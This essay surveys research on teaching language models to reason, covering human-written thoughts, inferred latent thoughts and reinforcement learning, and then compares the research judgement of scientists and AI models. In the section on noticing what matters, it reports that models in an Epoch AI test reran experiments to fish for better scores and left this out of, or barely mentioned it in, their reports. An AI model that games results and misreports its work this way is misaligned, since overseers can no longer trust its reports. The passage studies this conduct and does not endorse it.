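MIRI wanted about 100 stories, each with about 1,000 steps, and each step with some 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. It estimated that a skilled author would need about two months to write one. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had obtained neither the dataset nor a person who could build an organisation to produce it, and the field had moved on. The project is evidence that written thoughts are slow and expensive to collect, but it never tested whether they work as training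 data.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, ran that test on a small scale. They took 50 problems from a forum for competition mathematics and asked volunteers, all former competitors, to solve them and write down their thinking. The solutions went through four rounds:

1. The volunteers explained their thinking in much more detail than a textbook would.
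2. They divided each solution into labelled stages, including "But wait..." where they met an obstacle.
3. They added simple special cases near the start, as a teacher might.
4. They put the steps in the order in which someone might have discovered them, because the team had noticed that people often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it.

Du and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version separately. They also trained it on traces that a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written for the same 50 problems, and on solutions from an ordinary chat model. They gave each trained model 64 attempts at each of 256 recent competition problems. In the last column of the table, a problem counts as solved if the most common of the 64 answers was right.

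| Training text | Examples | Average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but 20 reasoning traces in the prompt | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, round 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, round 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, round 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, round 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Round 4, edited by a model (two versions) | 50 | 7.8% and 10.0% | 18.0% and 15.6% |
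| Chat model's solutions (five versions) | 2,499 to 4,953 | 11.1% to 12.4% | 14.5% to 15.8% |
| Reasoning model's traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Larger comparison model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

The model trained on human solutions did no better than the untrained model with examples in its prompt. When trained on the reasoning model's traces instead, it easily beat a mathematics model more than twice its size. Training on 20 traces was enough to reach 17.1%.

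### Why the human solutions taught so little

One explanation is that the volunteers did not write down their actual thinking. Du and colleagues point out that people usually solve a problem informally and then compose a solution, so what they write is a reconstruction. This fits Dunbar's finding that scientists soon forget the steps that led them to an idea. The fourth round was meant to correct for this and did not help, but that doesn't rule out the explanation, because reordering a solution afterwards can't restore wrong turns that the author forgot or never wrote down.

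Another explanation is that the traces suited the student, the model trained on them. The reasoning model and the student both come from the Qwen team at Alibaba, so they probably write alike. The human solutions came from several authors with different styles, which makes it harder to learn a pattern from 50 examples. Accuracy rose when a model edited the human solutions, even though the editing made them shorter. *Shape of Thought* supports this explanation with tests on several smaller models. Paraphrasing human solutions to bring them closer to the student's writing style made them better training data. Training on a stronger model's traces could also help the student more than training on human solutions, even when every trace ended in a wrong answer.

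Du and colleagues also found that training on 50 traces with incorrect answers gave 21.2% accuracy, slightly more than training on traces with correct ones. Removing phrases such as "but wait" lowered accuracy only to 18.7%. The student model was therefore learning something other than the right answers or the most obvious verbal habits.

Similar style cannot explain the whole gap, because the chat model also belongs to the Qwen family and its solutions brought accuracy only to about 12%, even with thousands of examples. A reasonable reading is that style explains much of the difference between the human solutions and the chat model's, and that the reasoning traces contain something more, such as real exploration. The comparison is rough, though, because the chat model's solutions were less than half as long as the traces.

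The experiment used only 50 problems and one student model. Two smaller students learned little even from the reasoning model's traces. Fifty examples of any kind can't teach much mathematics, so the experiment mostly compares how well different texts prompt a model to use what it already knows. A large collection of human thinking might teach more. A fairer test would record people talking aloud while they work and include hundreds of problems worked by the same person. Du and colleagues are still optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could work, and have released all four versions for others to try.

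### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

A model can write thoughts for far more text than people can. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of its author's thinking and train a model to expand it again. The thoughts they add play the part of the missing thoughts in Xiang and colleagues' formula for hard solutions. The training loop works as follows:

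1. A stronger model writes thoughts for a small starting set of documents, split into passages of about eight sentences. Each thought supplies background knowledge and reasoning that could lead from the earlier text to the next passage.
2. The student trains on the thoughts and passages together. Half the time the thought comes first, which teaches the student to use thoughts when it predicts text. Otherwise the passage comes first, which teaches the student to infer a thought from a passage.
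3. The student writes several candidate thoughts, usually four, for each passage in a larger set of documents.
4. A program gives each candidate a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
5. A new student trains on the chosen thoughts and passages, and the loop returns to step 3.

For a thought Z and a passage X, the weight is

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

Here p(Z, X) is the probability the student gives to the thought followed by the passage, and q(Z | X) is the probability that it proposes the thought after reading the passage. Suppose the student gives two thoughts equal probability before seeing the passage and proposes them equally often. If one makes the passage 100 times as probable as the other does, it is 100 times as likely to be chosen. Dividing by q stops a thought from being chosen merely because the student proposes it often.

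To find out how useful such thoughts can be, Ruan and colleagues first left out the loop and had GPT-4o-mini write all the thoughts. The student was TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the source text was 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics. They trained each version of the student on up to 8 billion tokens, repeating data where necessary, and then tested it on MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

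| Training text | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of original pages, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

Training on pages with inferred thoughts led to higher accuracy than training on about 17 times as many pages without them. But GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, so the thoughts also passed on some of its mathematical knowledge. The paraphrases did too, so it is fairer to compare the 25.4% accuracy with thoughts to the 19.4% with paraphrases. Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping thoughts and text distinct. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts in as ordinary text, unattached to the passages they explained, accuracy fell to 22.4%. When the student had to reason in ordinary text during the test, it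 fell to 20.3%.

The full loop relies much less on a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini generated thoughts only for the starting set of 240 million tokens, and the student model then generated its own for a separate 1.9 billion. The student's MATH scores improved for at least three rounds and were higher than those of models trained on the original text alone.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, used the chat version of Gemma2-9B to infer the thoughts behind 150,000 passages on science and mathematics and 150,000 from American court opinions. They then used these thoughts to train the base version of the same model. Using two versions of one model removed most of the advantage of a stronger teacher. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the base model scored 65.8% before this training. Training on the legal passages raised its score to 66.7% without the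 thoughts and 68.1% with them. Training on the science passages raised it to 67.3% without the thoughts and 69.1% with them. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. Thoughts inferred from court opinions also improved answers to science questions, so the model had learned something more general than law.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found that adding inferred thoughts to ordinary web pages made a small model better at predicting the original kind of text, an improvement Ruan and colleagues did not find. With 32 thoughts inserted per page, the model predicted new web pages as well as if it had trained on 1.8 times as much real text. The equivalent figure was 1.48 times for 32 separate paraphrases and 1.64 times for the same paraphrases joined into one long document. About half of the advantage of thoughts over separate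 paraphrases might therefore come from longer documents rather than from reasoning. The thoughts again came from a stronger model, and Kim and colleagues consider this a greater concern for thoughts than for paraphrases.

### Whose thoughts are they?

An inferred thought can improve training even if it never occurred to the author. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples, a court explains why it will remove some details of two companies' bids from a published decision. The inferred thoughts portray a judge who wonders how to justify this, says "Hmm", and then thinks of the argument that publication would help competitors. The model invented this moment of discovery. The passage states that all the parties had agreed on what to remove, so the court may well have taken the argument from them.

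The method encourages such inventions because the model is given the passage before it writes the thought. It can write towards a known conclusion, and nothing in the method pushes it to include ideas that led nowhere. Krebs had no cycle in mind when he tried ornithine, but a model given a paper on the urea cycle might write that he tried it because he suspected a link with arginine. That thought would be sensible and would make the paper's next sentences more probable. The weighting could not correct the error, because it favours thoughts that make the text more probable, and a false account of a discovery can do that better than the true one.

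A model is more likely to infer the right thoughts when there are few ways to think about a passage. In another of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples, an algebraic proof reads only "This is immediate from the definitions." The model filled in the definitions and the one-line argument, which is probably close to what the author had in mind. For less routine work, researchers could test the method on cases where the original thinking was recorded. For example, they could have a model infer the thoughts behind the first Polymath proof and compare them with the 800 comments that produced it.

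### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model to reason without recording or inferring human thoughts. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first training it on worked examples. The prompt told the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Training rewarded correct final answers and adherence to that format, whatever reasoning the model used.

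For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program gave each response i a reward rᵢ and calculated its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Leaving aside the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

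Checking and backtracking can spread in this way without anyone asking for them. Some responses happen to include a recheck of an earlier step. If those responses are right more often than the others, they tend to have positive advantages, and training makes everything in them more common, including the recheck. Over many thousands of questions, useful habits build up, while training's effects on useless ones roughly cancel out.

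During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model developed new ways of reflecting at particular stages. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may partly explain the timing because it gave the model more room to reconsider.

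This method works only where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Its science questions were multiple choice, and answering those is very different from choosing an experiment.

### Creating abilities or drawing them out

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities that the base model already has. They usually test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

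pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 problems that the base model rarely got right and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them, so the base models were mostly not guessing.

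Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It scores 2% with one attempt and about 92% with 128. If training raises its chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, it scores 45% with one attempt and 50% with 128.

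*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training can make a model lose solutions. The model may settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare right one. If a right solution appears in 1% of responses, a batch of 16 will contain none about 85% of the time.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in worked solutions and tested how well simple programs could detect them from the internal activity of a model with a billion parameters. They ran the test at 13 points during the model's training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the programs scored between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear improvement. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training did not change the quality of the model's thinking. But the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems had risen only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little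 improvement to explain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised their model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2%, perhaps because that word often begins text in which someone works through a problem.

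The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution. That supports the view that training draws out existing abilities, but the missing 4% may contain the hardest decisions, like the choice of the first node in the path-star puzzle. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at the same positions, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A sampling method that favours the base model's most probable solutions also brought no consistent gain on these problems. Training had apparently done more than make the base model's already probable choices more probable.

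Part of the case that training gives models new abilities is that it can let them solve problems unlike any they trained on, just by making them more reliable at steps they could already do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, its chance of completing five steps is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In the tests, the models' success on long problems followed their success on single steps fairly closely.

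Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because a problem with a 0.2% success rate is effectively out of reach for the base model. But the base model would have about a 91% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' standard, enough attempts would show that the base model already had the ability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The model also stopped solving other problems, which increasingly offset the gain, so a fall in the total number solved doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a problem with a 0.3% success rate has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 54% chance of being solved in the next 256. But when training updated the model only on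 the hardest group of problems, it solved more problems on difficult tests than the base model did, with 256 attempts per problem, which is harder to explain by luck.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports both effects in a single training run of a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Early training seems to have extended what the model could do, and later training made it more reliable within those limits.

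The limit arises when all 16 responses to a question are wrong. They all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by adding solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability and trained it on solutions to 20 of them before resuming reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few written solutions can therefore help a model solve more problems if they supply steps it would almost never find by itself.

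Overall, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at finding solutions it could already find within a few hundred attempts. It also somewhat widens the range of problems the model can solve, especially by combining steps the model could already take. Whether to call the result a new ability depends on how hard each attempt is to test. A base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is already useful to someone with an automatic checker, but not to a chemist who needs a month to test each suggestion.

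### Reasoning that works without being human

A reward for correct answers favours reasoning that reaches them, whether or not a person would reason that way. DeepSeek at first left out examples of human reasoning because it suspected that they would stop the model from finding better methods that people don't use. The resulting model, R1-Zero, sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward made the reasoning easier to read, left mathematics performance about the same and made programming performance slightly worse.

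The reasoning of the released model, R1, reads much more like a person thinking, partly because human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in that style, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the results before R1's own reinforcement learning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the style comes from DeepSeek's engineering, not from human-like intelligence.

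A model that could run experiments and was rewarded for finding out how the liver makes urea might test thousands of compounds until it found the effect of ornithine. It could then work out the same cycle that Krebs did, and its reasoning would earn the reward, which depends only on getting the right answer. But a historian would still need Krebs's notebooks to learn why he tried ornithine.

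## Research judgement in scientists and in current models

Research judgement, which people who study AI often call research taste, is the ability to choose good problems and experiments, notice what matters and know when to give up. A model can find the effect of ornithine by testing thousands of compounds, but only if each test takes little labour and material. Krebs had one student and could prepare only so many slices of liver, so he had to choose which compounds to test.

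Krebs needed all four parts of research judgement. He chose an important problem that tissue slices could help solve. He decided which substances to add, noticed that urea formed much faster than expected when he added ornithine, and stopped testing combinations that gave no useful results. A scientist can be good at one part and poor at another. For example, a careful experimenter can spend a career on an unimportant question.

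Feedback also comes faster on experiments than on the choice of problem. A badly designed experiment often gives disappointing results within weeks, but a badly chosen problem can look promising for years. Quick feedback makes learning easier, both for people and in model training, so one would expect models to be better at choosing experiments than at choosing problems. *TastyBench* calls designing experiments and interpreting their results "tactical taste", and compares it to choosing how to climb a mountain. Choosing a problem is more like choosing which mountain to climb, and takes a different kind of judgement.

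### How scientists seem to learn it

The usual view is that scientists acquire judgement by working beside someone who has it. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972 had worked under an older laureate. The laureates she interviewed tended to say they had learned less about facts than about standards and which problems were important. Krebs fits the pattern. He left Warburg's laboratory in 1930, a year before Warburg won a Nobel Prize, and won his own in 1953.

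Zuckerman's count doesn't show that famous scientists taught their students anything, because famous scientists can pick the best students. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tries to reduce this problem. It uses academic family trees for nearly 40,000 scientists, who published about 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. It compares students who trained with a future prizewinner before the prize with students of other mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time. The prize itself therefore could not have attracted better students.

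The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. The most successful students worked on original topics instead of continuing their mentors' research, and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. This suggests they had learned something more general than the content of their mentors' work, which anyone could have read.

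But Ma and colleagues could match people only on what databases record, and able students may recognise good mentors before those mentors win prizes. Suppose exceptional students have a 10% chance of winning a prize and other students 1%, regardless of mentor. If 10% of an ordinary mentor's students are exceptional, 1.9% of that mentor's students will win. For a future prizewinner's students to win twice as often without learning anything extra, 31% of them would have to be exceptional; to win four times as often, 73% would. Selection could therefore plausibly explain a doubling but would have to be extreme to explain the largest differences. Prizewinners may also nominate former students for prizes, which helps the students' careers without improving their judgement.

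### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collins studied one kind of judgement more directly by sending a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper which argued that the standard type of detector could not detect the waves. The author was a physics professor, and one respondent said he clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but the physicists decided not to study it. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for this decision, the first from Collins and the other seven from the physicists. The table groups these reasons and adds written evidence that might lead a reader to the same decision.

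| Reason for ignoring the paper | Written evidence that might serve instead |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | The assumptions that most papers in the field share |
| Unstated aspects of the style seemed wrong | The wording of known fringe and mainstream papers |
| They had never heard of the journal, the author or similar work by him (three reasons) | How often specialists cite them |
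| The author had achieved little | His publication record |
| The paper and journal kept citing the same few people | Citation patterns |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, a cause long out of date | Earlier papers of this sort and the replies to them |

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements through an apprenticeship and then through talk within closed groups of experts. Models don't have access to this talk, because it is mostly spoken and they aren't included in it. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they object that physicists would not accept a statistical measure of importance in place of understanding. Such a measure would reject every new idea, since each starts with almost no support in print.

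That objection also applies to some of the physicists' own reasons. Whether they have heard of an author is also a crude measure of importance, and it would exclude an unknown genius. One respondent volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". The physicists accepted some risk of missing a good idea to save time, and a model's judgements involve the same tradeoff.

Collins and Thorne did not show the fringe paper to any models, so they don't know how many would have dismissed it. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model's answer was no. The written record is enough for a model to answer correctly when specialists have settled a dispute in print. A harder test would give models and physicists a mixture of new papers and ask which are worth the time to read.

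A laboratory could also let a model listen to its meetings. Collins and Thorne accept that this is becoming possible but expect that the model would still lack something. Collins spent 45 years among these physicists and thinks he never fully shared their judgement because he had not first trained in physics as a whole. A model has at least been trained on the textbooks physicists study, though it has not been a student in a physics department.

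### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also argue that models often seem to get cleverer because people have written down more answers. Their test uses the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3.

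In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass. It still gave the usual answer, although the contestant could see where the prize was. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that either people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the answer by hand. In April 2025 they tried a new version of the problem in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tested advised switching to B. They also received 14 replies from people and discarded four as unsuitable. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer a goat.

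Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which holds one with probability 2/3, or ask for box C, as one person suggested. But the comparison gave the people an advantage, because Collins and Thorne had first explained the original puzzle and its solution to them, and this gave them a hint that the difference between the versions mattered. Two of the discarded replies were also bare answers from people who may not have thought of the goat. Of the ten who thought of it, two wrongly put the odds at 50:50, so the models did better on the probabilities.

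These models are now well out of date, but asking current ones the same question would not settle the matter. Collins and Thorne published the puzzle in April 2026 and predicted that models would solve it a year or two after people began to discuss it. A correct answer now would fit their explanation as well as it would fit an improvement in reasoning. A useful repeat would need new puzzles written after the training data ends, such as one in which shipwreck survivors play for one gold bar and two life jackets.

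### Choosing problems

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' research judgement against experts' opinions, because it can take years to learn whether a problem was worth solving. Experienced AI safety researchers individually scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with these experts about which proposal was better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

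Fable 5 made the experts' choice more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs where the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs belong to the 92, the model agreed with the experts in only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so the model seems to have applied a different standard from the experts'. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such pairs, models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question.

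The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before their discussions. Among confident judgements made afterwards, agreement rose to 68%, even though Baig and colleagues measured it between people who had been in different discussions. Some of the talk only corrected misreadings, but the result still supports Collins's view that experts form shared judgements partly by talking. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise their judgements. The respondent accepted this but argued that giving models more time to reason is a better comparison.

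All of these scores measure agreement, and the experts could be wrong about which projects would succeed. Bisht and colleagues worry instead that AI changes which problems people choose. Before turning to an AI tool, a person decides whether better batteries most need an electrolyte that is more conductive, more stable or easier to manufacture, and they may choose conductivity only because it is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6% as AI spread. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, but the narrowing is a reason to test whether models can recognise an important problem that has little data.

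### Choosing experiments

Models do much better once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model under test only described experiments and drew conclusions. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. This separated judgement from programming skill. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one processor.

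Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming model and the same limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure compares processor time at a score that both the expert and the model reached:

compute multiplier = hours the best expert needed / hours the model needed.

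Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, this is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40 hours. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

This is strong evidence that models can learn to choose experiments well without an apprenticeship, and comparing them with the best expert attempt made the test harder. But the problems gave unusually clear feedback, because a program could score each attempt quickly and accurately. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on four of the problems, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts had also received the scores, so the model would probably do better than 0.54 against people who lacked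 the same information.

The models' success did not depend on new ideas. Another model classified 540 of their chosen solutions and found none with an invented component. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either. Of these, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Skilful use of existing methods apparently worked well on these problems, at least within 40 hours.

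*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task that did require invention, set by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access to develop a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

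These percentages compare the models with a human method that had already succeeded, not with the work of a typical researcher. Most people who try to invent a training method fail. The models also had difficulties beyond coming up with the idea. Newer models whose training data probably described the human method still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when it was given the paper.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but they address a gap in other testing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most other tests cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

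### Noticing what matters

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical runs to benefit from chance. If scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, so a useless method can look useful. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye found that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. The models had the relevant knowledge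 and did not act on it, so records of good practice might not have helped.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a mistake that looks more like missing judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The biologists whom Dunbar recorded first blamed their methods for 88% of unexpected results, and anyone with that habit would have checked the token limit. Mathematical ability does not seem to produce this habit, since GPT-6 Astra had set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

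In November, Epoch AI repeated its test of real office and research work with six models, including two newer leading models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the requirements on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra satisfied 65%. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they will have trouble improving by criticising themselves.

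### Knowing when to stop

The models that missed anomalies in Ding and Li's 2025 study were much weaker than current ones, so the result mainly shows what to test again. More recently, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely stopped an experiment because the idea looked bad, and usually stopped one only when the code had a fault. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time and could drop that change if it failed.

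Models may be able to do better than this without more training. In one version of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and specified which results would make it stop. It used computing time about 1.38 times as efficiently as before, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no change. The model received no new training, so it could already work this way but seldom did.

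Stopping too early is also a mistake. Fable 5.1, one of the newer models in Epoch AI's test, appeared to have learned the successful human method from its training data. It began to implement the method but stopped after several negative results. The Glasgow physicists kept working through twenty poor suspensions because they trusted Checkhov. How long it makes sense to continue depends heavily on such trust. Suppose each attempt at a method that works has a 70% chance of failing because of some mistake, while a method that doesn't work always fails. After five failures, someone who started out 90% confident that the method works should still be about 60% confident, while someone who started at 50% should be down to 14%.

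### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics requires no manual skill, and a proof usually takes far less effort to check than a claim about the liver. Researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

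A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The method students learn takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion, leaving aside constant factors. The proof gives a faster method and shows that no method can have a lower exponent. Outside researchers have re-proved the first part, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a proof assistant.

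AI no longer solves mostly easier problems, as it did earlier. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI at that stage as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". Theoretical physics, which like mathematics can be done without a laboratory, has seen similar progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field.

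Mathematicians publish few of their failed attempts, and no corpus contained these proofs. So a system that starts from text can do much more than imitate published results, at least in mathematics. But predicting text may not have been enough to produce the proofs, because developers also use reinforcement learning, and systems can search for proofs and check them. The systems may also have reached the proofs without reconstructing the reasoning a mathematician would have used.

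A system with poor judgement can still succeed if it can check its attempts quickly. If each attempt takes time t and works with probability p, independently of the others, the average time to a success is t/p. If a mathematician's ideas each take a month to work out and one in 10 succeeds, a success takes 10 months on average. A machine that generates and checks an idea every minute needs about a week, even if only one idea in 10,000 succeeds. If every attempt required a month in a chemistry laboratory, the same machine would need over 800 years. Real attempts at a hard theorem are not independent, and the best systems surely choose better than this, but nobody can infer how good their judgement is from their success alone.

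The matrix result answers the worry that a human-like prior will keep a model from contradicting its field's consensus. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, but OpenAI's system reached an unpopular answer. A checker accepts a valid proof however unlikely it seemed beforehand, whereas someone still has to decide whether to believe a strange diffraction pattern like Shechtman's.

People had chosen these problems long before AI solved them, so the proofs don't show whether AI can choose problems well. People can also help with the proofs themselves. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents as they proved a case of the conjecture, which is a set of predictions in number theory.

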